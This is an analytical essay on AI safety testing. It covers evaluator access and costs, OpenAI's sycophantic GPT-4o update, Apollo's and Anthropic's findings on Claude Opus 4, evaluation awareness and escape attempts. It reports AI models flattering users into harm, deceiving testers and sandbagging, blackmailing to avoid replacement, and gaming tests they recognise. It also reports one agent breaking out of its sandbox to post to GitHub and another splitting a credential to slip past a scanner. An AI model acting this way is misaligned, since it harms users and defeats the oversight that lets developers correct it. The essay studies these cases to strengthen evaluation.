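As of July 2026, some evaluators were still getting days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reached the developer's usage limit before they could run large tests.

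Such limits matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model deceives its user once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs 300 tasks has about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once, and running 3,000 raises the chance to about 95%. In the earlier worked example, the test detected 80 out of 100 faulty models. If tighter limits halved that rate, 60 faulty models would pass instead of 20, and executives would see no bad result for any of them.

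Some tests are expensive to build. A company asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which a model must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, but that would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

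### What a full evaluation costs

Published testing costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result requires repeated runs. Running every test eight times on all nine models would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. A single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

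A single long task can be expensive. GPT‑6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), so one attempt using 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 at list price, depending on the mix of input and output. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time costs perhaps millions of dollars per year. These figures are for capability tests. An alignment test might cost less to run, but someone has to design believable scenarios and read what the model did in them.

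These are small sums for the developer. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, and Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions. Even the $320,000 for all nine models is less than 1% of $50 million.

Delay costs far more than testing. Outsiders can only guess how much a month's delay costs, but training costs allow a rough estimate. If a model costs $300 million to train and rivals will overtake it in six months, each month of waiting uses up about $50 million of that investment, before counting lost customers. That is more than 150 times the $320,000. A developer in a race can easily afford more tests, provided they do not hold up the launch. Independent evaluators have no launch to protect, but they have to find the money for computing.

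### Why evaluators stay on good terms with developers

Before a launch, only the developer can give an outsider access to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies provide this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing periods and limited connections to this dependence. Evaluators can understand without being threatened that if they demand another month or embarrass the company, they may not get the next model.

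OpenAI's contracts also give it control over what outside testers publish. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish anything based on an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay testers or cover their computing costs, and says that payment never depends on the results. Once a model is public, anyone can test it and publish the results without approval, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release it.

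OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it said their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

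Evaluators depend on developers to different degrees. Donations fund METR, though it also uses access and tokens that AI companies provide. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no material commercial dependency on it, but did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular.

This doesn't prove that evaluators soften their findings. METR complained publicly about how little time it had to test o3, and it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested in the same setup. Evaluators' dependence on developers probably has more effect on what they ask for, because they can report the faults they find but have little power to insist on extra weeks to look for others.

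Short testing periods are also partly a choice. xAI, an OpenAI competitor, said it gave an outside evaluator more than five weeks with its model Grok-4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they did with the time.

### What a late result can still change

METR first received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. In that time a company can add a filter, hold back a feature, switch to an older version or describe the problem in the system card, but it can hardly remove a tendency to deceive. Even if engineers retrained the model overnight, METR would typically need at least another week or two to repeat its evaluation, and OpenAI would have to delay the launch.

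Outside experts can have more influence when they give advice earlier. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI had outside experts review its worst-case tests over several weeks. It changed the tests in response to some suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others.

A test result that arrives just before launch also comes too late to protect the company itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company were using the model.

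### The proposal to test during training

Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that public release was no longer the important barrier, because "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". He had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Earlier tests would also give engineers time to change the training before anyone has promised customers a release date.

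Parts of this already exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' safety frameworks typically provided for tests during training as well as before release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, outside evaluators assessed the risks from AI agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since begun a longer collaboration with OpenAI, with regular assessments. It did not evaluate GPT-5.5 before launch, partly because of this collaboration and partly because it was short of capacity.

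Earlier testing also has drawbacks. Someone still has to test the finished model after testing a snapshot. Outsiders would also need to see more of the company's internal systems. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-launch test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to those systems. As long as companies grant that access voluntarily, evaluators who work inside a company for months will depend on its goodwill even more than those who visit for a week.

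## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testers who get only a few days with a model may miss its faults. But in April 2025, some of OpenAI's own testers sensed a fault in an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, before it launched. OpenAI released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot was praising almost anything users told it.

Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. It may flatter people, agree with their false beliefs or encourage their bad plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations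 celebrating hunger, which it wrote.

Sycophancy is a failure of alignment because the model can answer more frankly. It also violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Fortune pointed out that the spec already prohibited the assistant from flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

### How users' approval shaped the model

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

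The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives the honest response 5 and the flattering one 9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest response wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering response wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering response wins whenever feedback counts for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

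OpenAI had relied on users' approval before. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to their Wall Street Journal article, reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two responses they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them, and one person who worked on the model recalled a "wow" bump in daily users. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

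### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team talked to HH at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

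The people deciding on the launch therefore had this evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest scorers |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
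| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters people or agrees too readily | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but did not put it in a formal report. If the executives knew about the discussion, they overruled a specific concern about sycophancy rather than a vague unease.

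The missing evaluation was technically possible at the time, as Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company's launch checks did not yet include their work.

### Why OpenAI trusted the numbers

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later, OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

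OpenAI's launch process already favoured quantitative results. A bad safety evaluation could block a release, but those evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop launches. The Model Behavior team had no score to report for its unease, and no threshold at which that unease would block a launch. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position at Thiokol when asked to quantify his concern about cold seals.

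OpenAI's automated evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the A/B test could reward it because the test measured users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that approval, and then treated it as a reason to launch.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 updates are sycophantic. People enjoy flattery, so 90% of the sycophantic updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 50% of the sound ones. That leaves 90 sycophantic updates and 450 sound ones, so a good result raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 17%. If expert testers then feel uneasy about 60% of these sycophantic updates and 20% of the sound ones, they flag 54 sycophantic updates and 90 sound ones, and the chance rises to about 38%. Without the A/B result, the same unease would raise it only to 25%, so the experts' unease is more worrying when the A/B result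 is good.

Daily return rates are also hard to interpret. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use the chatbot more, so the study does not show that heavy use harms anyone. Still, given this result, a rise in daily use isn't clear evidence that people are better off.

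OpenAI may have overruled the testers because their evidence was qualitative and the competing evidence was quantitative, which fits the company's own explanation. It may also have done so because the testers' evidence was unwelcome, while the quantitative evidence supported launching a popular product. Telling these explanations apart requires a case in which the unwelcome evidence was quantitative. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on two behaviour evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This suggests that the form of the evidence mattered, although OpenAI had also changed its rules by the time it cancelled Astra.

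### From launch to rollback

OpenAI reversed its decision quickly:

- **24–25 April 2025:** OpenAI rolled out the update over Thursday and Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **26–27 April:** Users complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the problem.
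- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should see it later that day.
- **2 May:** OpenAI published its detailed explanation.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. This was the second time OpenAI had decided to accept a behaviour problem, and this time it knew about the sycophancy.

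### Harms and lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or which version of the model each person was using. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so this figure does not show how many cases ChatGPT caused either.

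Several families allege that the chatbot caused harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, claim that GPT-4o's sycophancy led to his death (Fortune, 2025). His conversations with the chatbot began in September 2024, so the case mostly concerns versions older than HH. OpenAI denied responsibility in court, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and ignored its suggestions to seek help (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). In another complaint, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing and knowingly made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's published account describes a mistake. Reporting on the April launch shows that the company discounted a warning, but this falls well short of proving that it intended the harm.

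Legal pressure on OpenAI has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it manipulated users to keep them engaged and citing sycophancy as evidence. In April, a federal judge had declined to pause a wrongful-death case, a procedural ruling that did not decide who was at fault. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

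### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to treat behaviour problems, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and a faulty personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B test results looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have blocked HH because of the Model Behavior team's unease.

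It also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI later made its models less sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

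But many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later decided to retire the model on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users attached to it. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Keeping GPT-4o available shows how hard it was for OpenAI to withhold a behaviour that customers wanted, although it did not technically break a promise about launches.

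The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is much better evidence that OpenAI applied the new rule, because a behaviour problem stopped that launch. But OpenAI had evaluation scores to support that decision. There is no comparable public example of OpenAI keeping its promise to block a popular model on qualitative evidence alone.

### Race pressure or the pursuit of users?

Race pressure explains little about the April decision itself. Neither OpenAI's account nor the New York Times investigation mentions a rival's launch or a deadline that OpenAI would have missed by waiting. People already had a working version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle". A delay of a week or two would probably have done OpenAI little harm. Even if it had done a tenth as much harm as a failure, the 38% chance in the example above would easily have justified waiting.

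OpenAI was also interested in user numbers before competition was at its fiercest. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023, when the chatbot was well ahead of its rivals, the company hired a firm to measure usage. He recalled that some colleagues found this controversial and asked why it mattered whether people used the product. A consumer company with no close rival would still want people to come back, especially if it needed billions of dollars from investors.

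Competition gave OpenAI another reason to value users' approval. The company closely watched LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one, and GPT-4o had reached the top of it with record scores. Training that pleased ChatGPT's users could therefore also help OpenAI beat other companies.

Race pressure became much more visible after the reforms. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year-end. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman also told staff to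 delay work on advertising, which suggests that keeping users had become more urgent than earning money from them.

OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But competition had led Altman to ask for more use of the kind of signal that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. That month executives also overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it. The Wall Street Journal did not report that those employees had found an alignment fault, so the decision shows that OpenAI was in a hurry but does not show that it broke its new rule.

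## Claude Opus 4 and the argument that test scenarios are unrealistic

A month after OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, Anthropic had much firmer evidence about its new model, Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to use it at all. Anthropic changed the training and released the model in May 2025, without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, an objection that a company can raise against almost any alignment test.

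### What Apollo found in the early snapshot

Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", then put it in situations where deceiving people would help it reach that goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It sometimes stuck to its lies when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging) when it discovered that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

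Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and did not consider the snapshot capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often, meaning it covertly pursued aims its developers did not intend.

### What Anthropic changed and what it retested

Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour. They attributed most of it, but not all, to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts. When a system prompt told it to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, an early snapshot searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but doubted that the omission explained everything, so it also made several other training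 changes.

The evidence on the final model was uneven:

| Behaviour | Tests on the final model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful system prompts | Anthropic repeated its own tests | Very rare, and usually only when testers also wrote part of the model's answer |
| Scheming in Apollo's scenarios | No results | Anthropic expected it to be roughly in line with other released models |
| Continuing an escape that the prompt described as already under way | Anthropic ran its own tests | Still largely present |
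| Blackmail to avoid replacement | Anthropic ran its own tests | Frequent in a scenario designed to provoke it |

Anthropic based its expectation about scheming on similar scenarios from an automated audit, in which another AI model invents situations and plays the people in them. Only Apollo could have rerun its tests exactly, because it had not given Anthropic the full details, as Anthropic (2025) explained in a later risk report. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called not hiring Apollo again "a strange choice", but praised the system card and thought companies that admitted no such risks were far worse.

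Technically, Anthropic did not overrule Apollo, because Apollo's advice concerned the snapshot. The snapshot never went on sale, and Anthropic fixed a serious fault in it. But customers had only Anthropic's assurance that the fix had also stopped the scheming. Anthropic's safety framework did not require anything more. It required tests for weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to work autonomously, so a high rate of deception did not cross a threshold.

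### The blackmail tests

In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The system prompt instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

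The model chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer, but less often. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

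Anthropic released the model because it found no coherent hidden goals behind this behaviour. Extreme actions were rare outside such scenarios, and the model nearly always described them openly. It was also bad at subtle sabotage, and consistently gave itself away even when testers told it to do something harmful in secret. Anthropic judged the model about as likely to misbehave overall as earlier models, but conceded that the risk might still be somewhat higher because the new model was more capable and people would probably give it more access.

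In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the main findings. Each model was given a harmless business goal at a made-up company and could send emails and read sensitive information. It then faced either replacement by an updated version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reported that the study included models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that models which normally refused harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage.

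Because other companies' models behaved the same way, a quirk of Anthropic's training could not explain the finding, which made it more credible. The shared fault also gave each company less commercial reason to act. Customers who objected to the behaviour had no obviously better model to switch to, and a company that delayed its launch would have left the market to competitors whose models had the same fault.

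### Reasons to discount the results

A sceptic can argue that the details of the scenarios are unrealistic. Apollo's tests used toy names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and few real assistants would learn from the same inbox that they are being replaced and that someone is having an affair they could exploit. The scenarios also force a choice, whereas an assistant at a real company can normally object, ask someone or do nothing. Anthropic similarly said that the artificial elements of Apollo's tests left the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

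Researchers also search for bad behaviour, which makes it seem more common than it is. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 16-model study, the researchers invented scenarios, adjusted them until a model failed, and measured how often the failure recurred. They warned readers not to rank models by these rates, because the scenarios might match some models' weaknesses better than others'.

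*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) questions how researchers interpret such tests. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. A threatening email that looks like evidence of a wish to survive might instead be the most likely continuation of a story about an affair and a shutdown.

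The sceptics' best evidence comes from real use. Anthropic wrote that the extreme behaviours did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts. More recently, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they responded in similar situations during real work. All six did worse in the tests, so a company that acted on those scores alone would have overestimated the danger.

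### Reasons to take them seriously

Rare situations come up regularly when enough people use a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers run 100 million sessions a week and one in 10 million resembles the blackmail scenario. A model that uses blackmail in 84% of those sessions would do so about eight times a week. Even if the rate in real offices were only 1%, there would be about five cases a year.

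Something close to the blackmail scenario has since happened outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected code proposed by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into changing his mind, although nobody had limited its choices to coercion or accepting the rejection.

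*OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* cites a study funded by the UK AI Security Institute. The study found that reports of AI deceiving people or getting round its safeguards were five times as common in early 2026 as in late 2025. Many more people were using AI agents by then, so the rate per task may have risen much less. But the reports undermine the claim that such behaviour occurs only in tests. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI safety researcher describes a milder everyday version, in which models do sloppy work on difficult tasks and oversell the results.

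Some tests have also caused trouble in the real world, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case involving a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post the results of an exercise only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the exercise's public instructions said to submit them to the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then posted its work on GitHub.

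In another case, a scanner detected a security credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running. In both cases the model had an ordinary task and an obstacle in its way, which is common for any AI agent, and neither case involved an affair or a threatened shutdown.

The realism objection is therefore stronger against some conclusions than others. The 84% figure shows that Anthropic's training had not ruled out blackmail, but it is almost no help in estimating how often Claude Opus 4 would have blackmailed someone at a real company. Similarly, Morton Thiokol's bench test was a poor guide to any single flight but correctly showed the effect of cold.

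### When a model recognises the test

A scenario that seems fake to a critic may also seem fake to the model. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts from its audit of the final Claude Opus 4 and found only five in which the model appeared to notice that the situation was artificial. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1–2% for an earlier Claude model and 20.6% for an experimental model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend on their own, but later reports also suggest that the rate is rising.

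In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Ivanov noted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that evaluation awareness was one of Apollo's reasons for giving no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

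Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. Hobbhahn reported that models' covert behaviour got worse when researchers suppressed this awareness and improved when they induced it. In November 2026 the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

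Peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and called it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also scored close to zero on most of peralice's other cheating tests, yet still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Its low scores may partly reflect an ability to recognise traps.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behaviour. A correct description of what the test measured improved its behaviour substantially, while a wrong description made it substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed wrong about what was being measured. A model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in real use. Peralice's result fits this pattern, because the added line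 told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour.

In the earlier worked example, the noisy test flagged 80 of 100 faulty models and 270 of 900 sound ones. Suppose half the faulty models it used to catch now recognise the test and behave well, while confusion about its purpose raises the false alarm rate among sound models to 40%. The test then flags 40 faulty models and 360 sound ones, so a model has a 10% chance of being faulty whether it is flagged or passes. Executives can no longer learn anything from the result and can reasonably ignore it.

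Testers usually detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Outsiders also cannot always read that reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for the UK AI Security Institute whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had full access to the reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

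OpenAI's partial remedy is to base tests on recent conversations with real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that runs a new model on simulated versions of real use, predicts from the results how often it will misbehave after release, and later checks that prediction. The method generally predicted better than traditional tests, and OpenAI has used its findings in release decisions. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot build such tests, because users' conversations are private.

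Rare dangers remain difficult to test for. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that researchers need to know how a model behaves in reality to confirm that it cannot tell a test from reality. In the case of an attempted escape, they run the test because they don't yet know how the model would behave.

### Removing a cause or training to the test

A better score may mean that engineers have removed the cause of the bad behaviour, or only that the model has learned to pass the test. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its tasks because training rewarded it for convincing reports. Engineers could remove the cause by checking the work and rewarding only finished tasks. Or they could write a few hundred test scenarios and penalise false claims in those. The second approach might teach the model to be honest in general or only when a prompt looks like one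 of the scenarios, and the test score would be the same either way.

An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI shows why the second outcome is plausible. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its work. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, against the leaders' wishes. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

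Anthropic made both kinds of repair to Claude Opus 4. Restoring the missing dataset addressed a cause. Another problem arose because Anthropic had mistakenly included in the training data about 150,000 published transcripts of an earlier experiment, in which a fictional company was training a model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were the model in that story. Anthropic removed most of the symptom by training Claude Opus 4 to answer the experiment's prompts normally. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment, because the model had already been trained on the transcripts.

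Anthropic also trained the model on a few dozen tasks made with its audit tool. Anthropic said these were too few to teach the model about the audit, and it saw no appreciable change even in the behaviours the tasks targeted. Claude Opus 4 is therefore unlikely to have passed the audit by memorising it.

The best way to tell a real fix from a superficial one is to use tests the engineers have never seen. Anthropic did not know the full details of Apollo's tests, so it could hardly have trained the model to pass them. Leaving these tests out before launch removed the most independent check on whether the fix had worked.

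Later Claude models give some reason for optimism. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and Lynch and colleagues have since tried new scenarios. In one, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. None of the five Claude models they tested sabotaged the experiment in secret, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. But Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly, without permission, in 13 of 20 runs, compared with two for the newer Opus 4.7.

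### Would an escape attempt be enough?

Better tests would not help if a company carried on after seeing the worst possible result. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop. He restated this in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. A responsible company might knowingly keep using a scheming model because it needed the model's help against a greater danger from other AI systems. A less responsible company might do so without such a justification.

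A company could explain away a single escape attempt in the same ways as a bad test result, by saying that the model misunderstood its instructions, that the circumstances were unusual, or that engineers have already fixed the problem. It would also have a reason to do so, because acting on the attempt would mean giving up its most capable model while its rivals kept theirs.

Shlegeris set out the least that he thought a reasonable company should do after finding a model scheming in normal use, and guessed that companies would do less. OpenAI's response to the model that got round its sandbox allows a rough comparison:

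| Shlegeris's minimum | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell the public | It published an account on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored access |
| Stop virtually all use of models at least as capable | It paused internal use of the model |
| Resume only if independent experts think this is the best way to reduce risk | It tested new safeguards and decided to restore limited access |

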